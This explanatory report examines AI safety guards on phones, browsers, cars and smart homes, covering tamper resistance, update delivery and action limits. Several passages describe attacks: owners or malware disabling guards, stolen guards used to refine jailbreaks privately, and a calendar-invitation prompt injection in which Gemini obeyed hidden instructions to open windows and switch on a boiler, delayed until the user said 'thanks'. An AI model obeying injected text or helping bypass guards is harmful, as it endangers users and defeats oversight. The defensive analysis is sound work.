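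Homeland Security News Wire's *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue* reports that the version of the formula published in October 2026 was right in 18 of 19 cases across seven models. According to 유, this means distinguishing immediate from delayed switches. Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue* gives 19 of 21 for predicting whether a model would switch immediately, later or never. The difference may be two borderline cases, since the researchers' February preprint left out two such cases to reach 15 of 16. With them included, the formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, while always predicting an immediate switch would have been right in 13.

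The guard failed on negation. A sentence such as "The Earth is not flat" contains all the words of the false claim, so its numbers resemble those of bad output. This would be a serious weakness on a phone, where a good answer often has to contradict a false or dangerous idea.

Wei Xing, an AI lecturer at the University of Sheffield, told Live Science that the researchers had tested only old, basic models and that their simplified model cannot represent safety training. Johnson replied that the models tested have the same basic design as current ones. Johnson and Huo accept that safety training can push good and bad output far enough apart to prevent a switch between them, but they argue that a new topic or a hostile prompt could bring the switch back. They have not yet shown this on the kind of model a phone maker would ship.

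If the formula works on current models, running it would take about as little computing power as running the probes that Anthropic and Google use. But somebody would have to write sample phrases for every kind of harm, and the formula would not flag harms that nobody thought to include.

### A test on real phones

The published results cannot be used to rank these designs, because their developers used different prompts, judges and hardware. A shared test would run every guard on the same phones, including one with 4 GB of memory, in the compressed form that the maker would ship. The main model would also have to be in memory, and the phone would have to be warm, because heat alone can halve its reading speed. Testers would record memory use, battery use, the average delay and the slowest checks.

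Testers would also need to adjust every guard to the same over-refusal rate before comparing how much harm each one misses. The harmless prompts should come mostly from volunteers' real phone use, with a separate set on sensitive subjects. The harmful ones should include long documents, several languages, pictures, conversations over several messages, and emails with hidden instructions. All the prompts should be new, so that no guard has an advantage from being trained on them. Running a large cloud guard on the same prompts would show how much protection people give up by keeping the check on the phone.

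Confirming a very low over-refusal rate takes thousands of prompts. To be 95 percent confident that a guard blocks fewer than one in 1,500 harmless requests, or one a month for someone who sends 50 a day, testers would need to run about 4,500 harmless prompts without a false alarm. They would need another 4,500 for each additional language. At 135 milliseconds per prompt, LiteLMGuard could check 4,500 prompts in about ten minutes.

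## Keeping a guard intact and up to date on devices the provider does not hold

A guard protects people only while the device is running it, and attackers will eventually find a way past any version. A cloud provider can replace its guard centrally because it owns the machines the guard runs on, but a phone maker has to keep a separate copy working on every phone it has sold and cannot control what owners do with their phones.

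### Owners, apps and thieves

A phone's owner may want to remove the guard because it blocks something they want to do. The owner has the hardware, plenty of time and, on many Android phones, an official way to replace the operating system. Malicious software can also attack the guard without the owner's knowledge, for example to suppress scam warnings. A thief may want to copy the weights, which can cost millions of dollars to develop.

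Theft is a safety problem as well as a commercial one. A thief can run a stolen main model without its guard on any sufficiently powerful computer, and can train away its refusals. Someone who steals the guard can test reworded prompts against it in private until one gets through, then use that wording on other people's phones. Stealing either is often easy. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study which found that most mobile apps leave their AI models completely unprotected. The rest encrypt the file, but an attacker can still read the weights from memory while the model is running.

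Hardware isolation helps protect a guard from thieves and malicious software. A trusted execution environment is a part of the device that the main operating system cannot read or change, so even an app that takes over the operating system cannot copy a guard stored there or alter its weights.

An owner can get around an isolated guard because the main operating system normally controls when the guard runs. An owner who controls that system can send requests straight to the main model. To prevent this, the maker can put the main model in the isolated part of the device too and encrypt its weights with a key that never leaves that part. If the isolated part releases answers only after the guard has approved them, an owner who disables the guard also loses the use of the model.

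Locking a phone's built-in model to its guard does little to stop a determined owner who can run the same model, or one about as good, somewhere else. Anyone can download OpenAI's gpt-oss models or Google's Gemma models, and some Gemma models fit on a phone. The lock still protects an owner who wants the guard to work, since malware can no longer switch off the guard and leave the assistant running.

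Research on defences has paid more attention to theft than to attempts to fool a model. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works published between 2019 and 2025. About a quarter of the attack papers and half of the defence papers dealt with theft of intellectual property. About a third of the attack papers dealt with adversarial attacks, which use specially designed inputs to make a model give the wrong result, but none of the defence papers did. Jailbreaks are attacks of this type, and isolation does not stop them, because the attacker only has to send the guard some text.

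### Running a model in the isolated part

Many phones already have a trusted execution environment called TrustZone, built into processors designed by Arm. It normally runs small programs, such as those that handle PINs and fingerprints. TZ-LLM, a system from Wang and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, runs a whole language model there.

Memory is the main difficulty. A phone can reserve memory for the isolated part at startup, but Llama 3 with 8 billion weights needs about 8 GB at 8 bits per weight. Reserving that much would leave too little for other apps, even when nobody was using the model.

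The alternative is to load the model for each request, which is slow. TrustZone can protect only a few contiguous blocks of memory, so the phone must first move other apps' data out of the way. On the researchers' test board, moving the data took up to 4.2 seconds for the 8 GB model. Starting the software took 2.3 seconds and decrypting the weights took 0.9 seconds. Including the time to read the file from storage, 11.6 seconds passed before the model could start on the prompt. Processing a 512-token prompt then took another 164 seconds, because programs in the isolated part normally cannot use the NPU and must run on the general-purpose processor.

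TZ-LLM shortens the wait by loading and computing at the same time. A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the software can fetch and decrypt the weights of later layers while the chip works on earlier ones. The software places each new piece directly after the last one in memory, which keeps the protected block unbroken. After the model answers, the software frees memory when other apps need it, starting with the weights the model uses last. The weights for the first layers stay in place as long as possible, so the next request can start immediately.

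Sharing the NPU is harder because ordinary apps also need it, for example to recognise objects in photos. The NPU's control software and the parts of the operating system it depends on contain more than 60,000 lines of code. Copying this code into the isolated part would give attackers many more places to look for mistakes, and restarting it at every switch would take 32 milliseconds.

Wang and colleagues left most of the control software in the main operating system, which still manages the queue of jobs and the chip's power. They put only about 1,000 lines of code in the isolated part. When a protected job reaches the front of the queue, this code cuts off the main system's access to the NPU and waits for any running job to finish before letting the NPU read the protected memory. It also checks that the job is genuine and in the right order, runs it, and returns the NPU to the main system.

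How much TZ-LLM slows a model depends on the setup it replaces. Compared with an unprotected model that also loads from storage for each request, TZ-LLM took 5 to 28 percent longer on average to produce the first word and wrote 1 to 5 percent more slowly. Compared with an unprotected model already in memory, it took 8 to 21 percent longer to start answering long prompts, but several times as long for short chat messages. While the model was reading a prompt, other programs ran up to 6.7 percent more slowly. TZ-LLM does not reduce the memory a model needs while running, so the largest model still took up about 8 GB until it finished answering.

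A guard often has to check short messages, but it is also much smaller. The small version of HaloGuard would take up 0.4 GB at 4 bits per weight. At the speeds measured on the test board, a phone could free the memory, read the file and decrypt it in about half a second, even without overlapping the steps. The phone could also avoid the wait by keeping the guard in the isolated part permanently. That would make 0.4 GB of memory unavailable to other apps, which is acceptable on a phone with 12 GB but hard to spare on one with 4 GB.

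Wang and colleagues designed TZ-LLM only to keep the weights secret. They excluded attacks that prevent the model from running, because a model that doesn't run cannot leak its weights. But these are the most important attacks on a guard. The main operating system still stores the encrypted weights and schedules the work, so malware that controls it can stop the guard from running by withholding the weights or not scheduling the work.

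If the main model also runs in the isolated part and needs the guard's approval to answer, blocking the guard stops the answers, and the owner notices at once. A scam detector for chat messages is more vulnerable because the messages arrive whether or not it is running. When no warning appears, the owner cannot tell whether the message is harmless or the detector has been blocked. The detector would need to show regularly that it is still working, using a signal that the main operating system cannot forge.

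### What Google's AISeal protects

Google is building a similar kind of isolation into Android. Help Net Security's *Android pushes new scam, theft, and AI protections in 2026 update wave* (2026) reported in May that Android 17 would include AISeal, an isolated environment for processing personal data with AI. Google gave more detail on 7 October in *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026), which describes AISeal as a vault that keeps personal data safe even if an attacker takes over the entire main operating system.

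AISeal uses a protected virtual machine, which is a small separate operating system running alongside Android on the same chip. pKVM, a program that runs beneath both, keeps their memory separate. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Security* page, the part of pKVM that enforces this separation has about 10,000 lines of code, compared with about 20 million in the Linux kernel that Android runs on. A smaller program is easier to check for mistakes. Google's *Android Security* says that pKVM is the first software security system for mass-market electronics to reach level 5 of SESIP, a security certification scheme.

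Ang and Jiang say the vault can hold a database of personal information from emails, messages and calendars, run language models, and run assistants that use both the models and the database. An assistant could then look up and summarise someone's appointments inside the vault, and only the summary would reach the main operating system.

So far only the database is available. Ang and Jiang describe running models in the vault as a future integration with AICore, the Android service that runs Gemini Nano. Elbalad News' *صندوق أسود داخل هاتفك* (2026) reports that Google has set no date for moving models and assistants into the vault or giving them direct access to the phone's AI accelerator. It also warns that a phone with a compatible chip may not run its assistant this way.

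The developer blog post *Android AICore and Gemini Nano*, by xckevin, explains that AICore includes Gemini Nano's safety filters as well as the software that delivers and runs the model. AISeal currently protects stored personal data, but not the filters that check what the model reads and writes. Google could move the filters into the vault along with the model, although Ang and Jiang do not include this in the uses they list.

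The vault's limits on outgoing data could act as another kind of guardrail. If an email contained a hidden instruction to forward private messages, the instruction might fail because only the assistant's final answer can leave the vault. But an attacker could try to get the private text into that answer. Elbalad News similarly notes that the controls do not guarantee against leaks.

An owner can still remove all this protection on Android phones that allow the bootloader to be unlocked. Unlocking it erases the user's data, and the owner can then replace the system software, including pKVM. The erasure keeps personal data from a thief who unlocks a stolen phone, but it does little to protect a guard from the phone's owner, who can make a backup first.

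A provider can at least find out that a phone is unlocked, because the phone's hardware signs a certificate that records its state. The provider could refuse to send new models to such a phone or answer its requests in the cloud. But this would also hurt people who replace Android for privacy or because the phone's maker no longer supplies security updates, and it would not affect a model the owner had already extracted.

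Like TZ-LLM, pKVM does not guarantee that the isolated software gets to run. The Android Open Source Project acknowledges that a compromised main system can deny the virtual machine memory or processor time. Its developers accepted this because it keeps pKVM small and leaves the main system in control if the isolated software misbehaves. The choice makes sense for a database of private messages, which stays secret if the software that opens it never runs. A guard in the virtual machine would need the phone to fail closed, blocking the language model whenever the guard is not running.

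### Flaws in the isolated hardware

Isolation also depends on the security of the chip. *Speed Kills*, a 2026 study of seven AI accelerators, found that malicious apps could misuse six of them to take actions the apps had no permission to take. The problem affects more than 100 million devices.

In March 2026 researchers at Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, disclosed a flaw in phones with MediaTek chips that exposed PINs and other secrets the isolated part is supposed to protect. TechRadar's *Smartphones were never designed to be vaults* reports that about one in four Android phones has the combination of chip and security software that Ledger blamed. Trustonic, which makes the software, replied that the same version works securely on other manufacturers' chips. Android Authority's *That major MediaTek security flaw may have affected more Android phones* reports Trustonic's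 suggestion that MediaTek phones without its software might also be affected.

MediaTek sent phone makers a fix on 5 January, eight weeks before the flaw became public. Each maker then had to build the fix into its own software and send it out, and each owner had to install it. A guard in the isolated part would have depended on all of these steps, and its developer could not have sped them up.

### Chrome's 4 GB download

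Google already delivers a language model to many devices it does not control. The desktop version of its Chrome browser downloads Gemini Nano, which helps people write and checks web pages for signs of scams. According to the blogger Vivian Voss, Chrome does not offer the feature on phones, but a phone maker that wanted to install or replace a model of this size would face the same problems.

According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), Chrome runs a short test to estimate the speed of the computer's graphics processor. Depending on the result, it downloads a version of its built-in model with about 4 billion weights or one with about 2 billion. A computer that fails the test can still run the model on its general-purpose processor if it meets other requirements. Otherwise it gets no model.

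Kerns (2026) reports in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* that the computer also needs about 20 GB of free storage and an unmetered internet connection. Google told Kerns that the installed model takes up only about 4 GB. On a 128 GB laptop, 20 GB is nearly a sixth of the storage. These rules keep Chrome from filling small disks or running up data charges, but they also exclude people with cheap computers or only mobile data. In *Google Chrome has been silently pushing a 4GB AI model*, Sims checked two Windows 11 computers a few years old and found that neither was eligible.

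Many eligible people did not know they had the model. In spring 2026 Alexander Hanff, a computer scientist and lawyer who writes as That Privacy Guy, complained in *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* that Chrome installed the model without asking and downloaded it again if the user deleted it. Hanff had created a new Chrome profile on a Mac for automated tests. Nobody had typed or clicked anything in it, but the Mac's own log of file changes showed that the model arrived the next day. The installation took 14 minutes and 28 seconds.

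A website may have triggered the download. According to Google's documentation, if scam detection is on, a web page can start the download in a new profile just by checking whether the model is available. Hanff's automated test was visiting a series of websites at the time.

Hanff argues that the download breaks European privacy law, which generally requires consent before a company stores information on someone's device. The law exempts what is strictly necessary to provide a service the person has asked for, but Hanff points out that Chrome works without the model. Tom's Hardware notes that no court has tested these claims.

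Hanff also estimated the downloads' energy use and carbon emissions. At 0.06 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte, one download uses 0.24 kilowatt-hours, and at 0.25 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, it emits 0.06 kilograms. That comes to 24 gigawatt-hours and 6,000 tonnes for 100 million devices, or 240 gigawatt-hours and 60,000 tonnes for a billion. Google does not publish the number of devices, so the true total could be well outside this range. The method probably overstates the effect of one extra download, because network equipment uses much of its power whether or not it is busy. But the estimate leaves out later updates, each of which is another full download.

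Google replied, in a statement quoted by 9to5Google's *Google Chrome takes up 4GB of storage on your computer for AI* (2026), that Chrome had offered the model since 2024. It said the model provides scam detection and other features without sending people's data to the cloud, and that Chrome removes the model when a computer is short of resources. In February, Google began adding a setting that deletes the model and prevents further downloads. 9to5Google found the setting on a Windows computer but not on a MacBook with the same version of Chrome.

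The "On-device AI" switch turns off all the features that use the local model. Someone who turns it off to free 4 GB of storage, or because they dislike AI writing tools, also loses the local part of the scam check. A separate guard with its own switch would avoid this. Installing it without asking would also be easier to justify, because it would be much smaller and people expect a browser to protect them from scams.

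Chrome can also remove the model without the user's involvement, which Voss says it does when free space falls below 10 GB. According to Google, this can happen at any time, even while the model is answering a prompt, and Chrome does not download the model again until a website or other program requests it. This is a sensible way to manage storage for a writing tool, but a phone maker could not treat a guard the same way, because an owner who filled the phone with videos would lose their protection without knowing it.

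### How much data a correction takes

Google says that every update to Gemini Nano in Chrome downloads the whole model, because the weights can change so much between versions that computing and applying only the differences would be slow. Chrome keeps using the old model while the new one downloads, then switches without interruption.

Some corrections are much smaller than a whole model. The table shows what it would take to send three kinds of correction to a billion devices, assuming a connection of 20 megabits per second and Hanff's figure for energy. The comparison with mobile traffic uses Ericsson's estimate of about 7.6 exabytes a day worldwide.

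| Correction | Size per device | Data for a billion devices | Compared with one day's mobile traffic | Download time | Energy by Hanff's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained main model | 4 GB | 4 exabytes | 52 percent | 27 minutes | 240 gigawatt-hours |
| Separate guard | 100 MB | 0.1 exabytes | 1.3 percent | 40 seconds | 6 gigawatt-hours |
| List of rules | 100 KB | 0.1 petabytes | 0.0013 percent | 0.04 seconds | 6 megawatt-hours |

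A provider could send the list of rules every day for 100 years and still use less data than it would to send one new main model. Sending the main model to all one billion devices within a day would take an average of 370 terabits per second. The provider would have to spread the downloads over weeks, and the last devices in the queue would have the old version until then.

A 100 MB guard would have about 200 million weights at 4 bits each. LiteLMGuard is smaller, at 60 MB, while the small HaloGuard would need four times as much data. A 100 MB monthly update would add 1.2 GB a year to each person's data use, which many people could download over a mobile connection. A 4 GB monthly update would add 48 GB, nearly two months of the average smartphone's mobile data.

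Small guards are also easier to test. If a maker retrains the main model to fix a gap in its refusals, any of the model's other abilities may change too. The maker also has to compress the model again and test each compressed version for safety. After changing a separate guard, the maker mainly has to check what the guard now misses and what it wrongly blocks.

A list of rules is the quickest way to correct a guard, but it works only for attacks that someone can describe precisely, such as a known scam website or a phrase from a widely copied jailbreak. An attacker who changes the wording may get past it, so rules are useful mainly for the days or weeks it takes to retrain the guard. If the phone can also use a cloud guard, a temporary correction of only a few bytes could make the phone send more requests there.

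A guard could also be a small add-on to the main model. Chrome uses LoRA weights to adapt Gemini Nano to particular tasks and checks for new ones every day. The soft prompt that Alfarra and colleagues trained for a 3-billion-weight model is only 0.6 MB, so sending it to a billion devices would take 0.6 petabytes of data. But these add-ons work only with the model they were trained for, and Google says each new version of Gemini Nano needs a new set of LoRA weights. A separate guard that reads text can stay the same when the maker replaces the main model, although the maker should still test the two together.

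Chrome already appears to divide its downloads in this way. Hanff's log shows that four smaller models arrived at the same time as the main one, and Hanff identifies them as models for checking text and routing prompts. Chrome registers them separately, so Google could presumably replace one without resending the 4 GB main model. The main model's version number began with 2025.8.8, although Hanff's computer downloaded it in April 2026. If that number is a date, new users were still getting a model from the previous August.

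Fast delivery also quickly spreads mistakes, such as the overly strict filter in Apple's test software. Makers normally limit such damage by sending an update to a small share of devices first. But 1 percent of a billion devices is 10 million. If each handles 50 requests a day and the new guard wrongly blocks one more request in 100, the trial will block 5 million more harmless requests a day. Unless some users in the trial share error counts, the maker might not find out before sending the update to everyone else.

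The device also has to refuse old versions of the guard. A digital signature proves that the maker issued a guard, but an outdated guard with a known weakness also has a valid signature, so an owner or a malicious program could reinstall it. To prevent this, the device needs to record the latest version number where the main operating system cannot change it, and reject anything lower. Isolated storage does not provide this protection automatically. The Android Open Source Project warns that its encrypted storage for virtual machines cannot detect every case in which someone restores older data.

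### From a reported weakness to a repaired phone

Researchers got past Apple's local filters in 76 of 100 tests and reported it to the company on 15 October 2025. They saw a fix 160 days later, on 24 March 2026. Anthropic's new cloud classifier for Claude Fable 5 took about two weeks, but the comparison is not entirely fair, because Anthropic had withdrawn its model and so was under more pressure than Apple. It is also unclear from the dates how much of the 160 days Apple spent developing the fix and how much it spent waiting for a suitable software release.

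After Apple released the fix, people still had to install it. Apple reported in June 2025 that about four in five iPhones that used its App Store were running iOS 18, which was then nine months old. Android phones get new versions much more slowly because each manufacturer has to adapt them. In December 2025, six months after Android 16 was released, Google found it on less than 8 percent of active devices. More than 40 percent were still using Android 12 or older, for which Google no longer issues security fixes. Most of those devices will probably never get another repair to their operating system.

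These figures are for major versions of the operating system, and a smaller fix can spread faster. A simple formula gives an idea of how many devices remain exposed. If some never update and the rest do so at a steady rate, then

share still exposed = share that never updates + (1 − share that never updates) × 2^(−days since release ÷ days for half to update)

Suppose 10 percent of devices never update, and every two weeks half of the other devices that still have the weakness install the fix. About 33 percent of all devices would still have the weakness after four weeks, and about 11 percent after 12 weeks. Out of a billion devices, that is 114 million, including the 100 million that never update. Faster downloads would help in the first weeks but would hardly change the number left after 12.

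Devices that miss an update matter more for some threats than for others. If an attacker sends everyone an email with hidden instructions for the model, each updated phone is one fewer victim. But an owner who wants the model to explain how to make a weapon can refuse the update.

Makers can reach more old phones by keeping the guard separate from the operating system. Help Net Security describes an Android protection that checks with a bank's app whether a call that appears to come from the bank is genuine, and it works on Android 11 or later. Another protection it describes watches how apps behave and can receive new detection rules as threats change, but only on Android 17. The rules may be small enough to send to any phone, but older phones have no software that can use them.

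Keeping a guard up to date conflicts with protecting it from tampering. On most phones, including old ones, an ordinary app can update its guard through an app store, but malicious software that takes over the operating system can alter the guard. A guard in an isolated virtual machine is much harder to alter, but it needs a recent phone with a suitable chip, and Android starts only virtual machines that Google or the phone's maker has signed. A maker could put the program that runs the guard in the virtual machine and let it accept new weights and rules separately, after checking their signature and version number, so that the program itself would rarely need to change. Phones without suitable hardware would still have to run the guard as an ordinary app. For many of their owners, malware that could disable the guard would be a smaller risk than having no guard.

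## What changes in cars and home appliances

Most people replace a phone after a few years, and any weak guard on it is replaced too. Cars last much longer. The research firm S&P Global Mobility put the average age of American cars and light trucks at 12.8 years in 2025, so a car built in 2026 may still be on the road in 2040 with its original processor and memory. Refrigerators can last as long, and speakers and appliances usually have much weaker chips than phones. An assistant in a car or home can also take physical actions, such as opening the car's front trunk or turning on a boiler.

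### Which assistants run in the car

A car has a large battery and room for cooling, so energy and heat limit it less than they limit a phone. Memory is harder to add. NVIDIA, which sells computers to carmakers, says an in-car assistant needs a model of at least 7 billion weights that responds within half a second and writes more than 30 tokens a second. At 4 bits per weight, such a model takes up 3.5 GB, and reading it 30 times a second requires a memory bandwidth of 105 GB per second. NVIDIA offers an additional computer, the "AI Box", for car designs whose own electronics can't meet these requirements.

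Mercedes-Benz chose smaller models instead. According to Mercedes-Benz's *Next Generation in-car intelligence* (2026), models from the American company Liquid AI run on hardware already in Mercedes cars, including E-Class cars from model year 2024. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that the carmaker began sending the models over the air to some North American cars in October. The car handles most commands itself and sends harder requests, such as restaurant suggestions, to larger models in the cloud.

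Other assistants depend more on the cloud.

| Assistant | Where it processes requests | Without a connection |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes CLA, 2025 | Speech recognition in the cloud, speech output in the car | no data |
| Mercedes with Liquid AI, from October 2026 | Mostly in the car | Basic functions work |
| BMW iX3 with Amazon's Alexa+, 2026 | Mostly in the cloud | Windows, climate and saved destinations work |
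| Rivian R1, from May 2026 | Cloud, for its full capabilities | no data |
| Rivian R2, from October 2026 | In the car, according to Rivian's plan | Everything works, according to Rivian's plan |

The CLA's details come from its speech supplier, Cerence AI (2025). Rivian's *New Software* explains that the assistant in the older R1 cars needs the cloud for its full capabilities. For the R2, Rivian promised a computer that would let the assistant run "entirely offline" at launch. The assistant was not ready in time for the launch, and *Rivian Assistant Coming to R2 in October Software Update* (Castillo, 2026) reported that owners would get it in a later update. "Entirely" must be an exaggeration, since no car can fetch the weather or move an appointment in Google Calendar without a connection.

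*BMW Alexa+ Integration* (BMWBlog, 2026) describes how the BMW falls back on simpler speech recognition in the car when it loses its connection, as in a tunnel. The driver can no longer ask for a restaurant, but there is also much less need to check what the car says, because software that only recognises a set of commands can't write a harmful answer. A Mercedes with Liquid AI's models still has a language model in the tunnel, so any check on that model has to work without a connection too.

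Amazon's staff told BMWBlog that Amazon and BMW can add features without updating the car's software. Those features could include a better guard. But the car then depends for its whole life on somebody running the service and on a mobile network it can use. When American operators shut down their 3G networks in 2022, many older cars lost their connected services.

### How far the assistant is from the brakes

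Mercedes wants its assistant to adjust things like heating and entertainment, not to drive, according to PYMNTS's *Mercedes Hopes to Woo Motorists With In-Car Conversational AI* (2026). Voice control in other cars already reaches some settings that affect driving. BMW's i7 manual includes "Sport mode" and "Increase the ACC distance" among its sample commands; the second makes the adaptive cruise control leave a larger gap to the car in front. Rivian's assistant can change the drive mode and the ride height. In InsideEVs's *AI-Powered Coffee Runs And Service Visits Are Coming To Rivians In 2027*, Rivian's software chief, Wassym Bensaid, says drivers should eventually be able to do everything by voice that they now do on the touchscreen.

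Carmakers traditionally keep entertainment and driving functions on separate computers. A gateway between them forwards only certain messages, so the entertainment system might request a new cruise-control distance but could not send a command to the brakes. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek got past such a barrier in a Jeep. They broke into its entertainment system over the mobile network, reprogrammed a chip that connected it to the rest of the car, and disabled the transmission while a journalist was driving on a motorway. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after the hack.

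Newer designs share more software between the car's systems. Mercedes's operating system, MB.OS, connects entertainment, driver assistance, comfort and electric propulsion, according to Fakti.bg's *Mercedes Connects Meta’s AI Glasses to Its Cars* (2026). This makes the permissions inside that software more important, though it doesn't mean that the assistant can reach the brakes. The announcement of the Liquid AI partnership doesn't describe those permissions. NVIDIA's AI Box is easier to reason about, because it exchanges only tokens and camera data with the dashboard computer and leaves the car's core electronics unchanged. An attacker who takes over its language model can still only send requests to the dashboard computer.

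Tesla has gone furthest in limiting what its assistant, Grok, can control. When Rivian launched its own assistant in May, Electrek described Grok's inability to control the climate, media or other core functions as a shortcoming. This restriction is also a very effective safeguard, since no jailbreak can make Grok open a window if it has no way to do so.

### "Open the windows" at motorway speed

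Suppose a BMW is driving through a tunnel with no connection at 120 kilometres an hour when its microphones pick up "BMW, open the windows".

The car's speech recognition turns the spoken words into a command. A guard model would allow it, since the driver could give the same command in a car park. A guard model in the cloud can't be reached in a tunnel. At 33 metres a second, the car takes about a minute to drive through a two-kilometre tunnel, and it would have to wait that long for permission to carry out the command.

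The risk of opening the windows depends on the car's speed, which the car already measures. Suddenly opening every window at 120 kilometres an hour could startle the driver and blow loose papers around. But the driver may urgently need air, for example because a passenger is ill or the cabin smells of smoke. A sensible rule might be that above 100 kilometres an hour, the assistant opens the windows a few centimetres and requires a second command to open them fully. If the rule wrongly blocks a request, the driver can press the switch in the door. Refusing a command when in doubt is therefore much less of a problem here than on a phone, where the assistant may be the user's only way to do the task.

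The car also has to account for who spoke. The BMW's assistant responds to the word "BMW" alone, and BMWBlog's reviewer complained that it would wake up whenever someone mentioned the brand. The voice it hears could be a child's in the back seat or one on the radio. Rivian lets drivers call the assistant with a button on the steering wheel. Requiring that button for commands that move parts of the car would prevent a voice on the radio from opening the windows.

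The same BMW handles closing windows differently. BMWBlog's reviewer asked a European iX3 to close its windows, and it did so at once, although a closing window can trap a hand. A BMW product manager said American cars will refuse because of US regulations and tell the driver why. The refusal is set by a fixed rule, and the language model only has to explain it.

A car with its own language model may also open the windows when someone says it's stuffy. This gives the model more ways to misunderstand people. But if a rule about when the windows can open is in the computer that controls the window motors, it applies to every command, including those the model sends by mistake.

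### Why speakers send speech to the cloud

A smart speaker usually listens for its wake word locally and sends what follows to a data centre, mainly because hardware that can run a language model is expensive. The M5Stack module runs a small language model very slowly, yet it costs about twice the 50 dollars Amazon charged for the fourth-generation Echo Dot at launch. Sending speech takes little bandwidth. At 24 kilobits per second, a five-second command is 15 KB, which uploads in less than a tenth of a second at 1.5 megabits per second. Refrigerator makers face the same choice between local and remote processing, and Samsung's latest food recognition relies on Google's cloud.

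Some Echo owners could once turn on "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", a setting that made the speaker convert speech to text itself and send Amazon only the text. *Alexa Removing “Do Not Send Voice Recordings” Feature* quotes Amazon's list of exceptions, which included calls, messages and the recordings used to teach Alexa someone's voice.

On 28 March 2025, Amazon withdrew the setting that let users stop Alexa from sending it their voice recordings. In an email quoted in Malwarebytes' *Amazon disables privacy option* (2025), Amazon told customers that it was expanding Alexa with generative AI features that "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". Few people were affected, because the option had existed on only three Echo models, in the United States and in English, according to BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*.

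The privacy objection is that people bought a speaker with this choice and Amazon later removed it. They could still tell Amazon not to save their recordings, but an article in The Conversation (2025) pointed out that this would now disable personalisation. A recording also reveals more than its transcript, including who is speaking, their mood and who else is in the room. A speaker that wrongly detects its wake word can also send a private conversation.

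Amazon's reason explains why the language model had to be in the cloud, but not why the audio had to go there. The three Echo models could already transcribe speech, and both a language model and a text guard can work from a transcript, so checking the words for safety did not require sending audio. Sending it may improve recognition and let the assistant respond to tone.

### A calendar invitation that operated a home

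*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, August 2025) demonstrated an attack on a cloud assistant that both reads messages from strangers and controls a home. The researchers hid instructions in a Google Calendar invitation. When the user asked Gemini, Google's assistant, about upcoming events, it read the invitation and followed them. In the demonstrations, Gemini opened a flat's windows, switched on the boiler and turned off the lights.

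According to Android Authority, the assistant could delay the household actions until the user typed something as ordinary as "thanks". By then the user had no reason to connect the open window with the calendar.

The researchers described 14 attack scenarios and rated 73 percent of the threats they analysed as high or critical, based on expert judgment of likelihood and damage rather than the share of attacks that worked. They had told Google about the threats in February, and Google worked with them on fixes before they published. Particle.news' *Google Reinforces Gemini Defenses After Calendar Invite Promptware Attack* lists Google's measures as classifiers that look for suspicious instructions, filters on the assistant's output, stricter handling of links, and user confirmation before sensitive actions. Nassi and colleagues judged that such measures could lower the risks to between very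 low and medium.

A model running in the home could make the same mistake as Gemini, because the problem comes from combining untrusted text with the power to act. Cars are starting to combine them too. Rivian's assistant reads text messages and Google Calendar, has worked with Gmail since October, and controls the front trunk and ride height. Whether a similar attack would work there depends on the limits Rivian has placed between the text the assistant reads and the controls it operates.

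### Limiting actions instead of judging language

A speaker or a car can do only a fixed number of things, so its maker can write a rule for each of them, whereas a guard model has to handle anything a person might say. BMW already has such rules for the screen. TimesLIVE's *BMW’s Alexa-powered AI makes predefined voice commands obsolete* (2026) reports that the iX3 shows video calls only while parked and switches to audio as soon as the car moves, whatever anyone says to it.

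| Limit | Example | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of allowed commands | The assistant has no command for the brakes | Anything not on the list | Misuse of what is on the list |
| Range of values | Heating never goes above 25 °C | Extreme settings | Heating an empty house for a week |
| Condition | The front trunk opens only when the car is parked | Dangerous actions on the move | Opening it in the street at night |
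| Confirmation | The phone asks, "Open the bedroom window?" | Actions the user did not want | Requests the user approves without thinking |

These rules need almost no memory or computing power. Two hundred of them at 50 bytes each take up 10 KB, about a forty-thousandth of the memory of the small HaloGuard at 4 bits per weight, and checking one takes a few comparisons. They also suit a device that has to last 15 years, because attackers will find many new ways to phrase a request in that time, but a window motor will not become capable of anything new.

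Rules are also easier to test. If a car has 40 voice-controlled actions, three speed ranges, a connection or none, and either has or has not just read outside text, there are

40 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 480

cases. A carmaker can run all 480 after every update. Nobody can do this with language, since even ten-word sentences from a vocabulary of a thousand words allow 10³⁰ combinations, though most of them are nonsense.

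The last of those conditions is meant for attacks like the calendar invitation. Once the assistant has read text from outside, it could ask for confirmation before operating any device. Because of the "thanks" trick, this rule has to apply for as long as the text stays in the assistant's memory of the conversation. The BMW's assistant keeps a conversation for 16 or 17 exchanges, or about an hour. A driver who asked about the day's appointments would have to confirm every window and seat command for an hour, and would soon say yes without listening. The maker can reduce the annoyance by exempting harmless actions, such as seat heating, or by having the calendar read by a separate copy of the model that can't control devices.

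When the device asks for confirmation, it should name the action and accept only an answer to that question, so that "thanks" doesn't count. A button is more reliable than a spoken "yes", which can come from a passenger or the television. A driver can press a button on the steering wheel without looking at a screen.

Such limits would not stop all nine of the attack outcomes listed on the project website of Nassi and colleagues. Rules for household devices would cover the three that involve the windows, the boiler and the lights. Requiring the user's confirmation before the assistant deletes an event, starts a video call or opens a web link could stop four more. These include the theft of emails and of the user's location, both of which went through the browser. But the user might well approve the link, because a web address that contains stolen text can look like any other. The remaining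 two outcomes, abusive text and spam, involve no action that a rule could block.

Harmful advice gets through for the same reason. Rivian's assistant answers questions such as how to change a tyre, and if it gives the wrong place for the jack, the car can fall on someone even though the assistant has not operated any motor. Rivian reduces this risk by drawing answers from the owner's manual, but someone still has to check the answers. Rules that allow an action also allow it when it is unwise. BMW's assistant can explain the car's speed warning and turn it off on request, which is convenient but dangerous if the driver doesn't know the speed limit.

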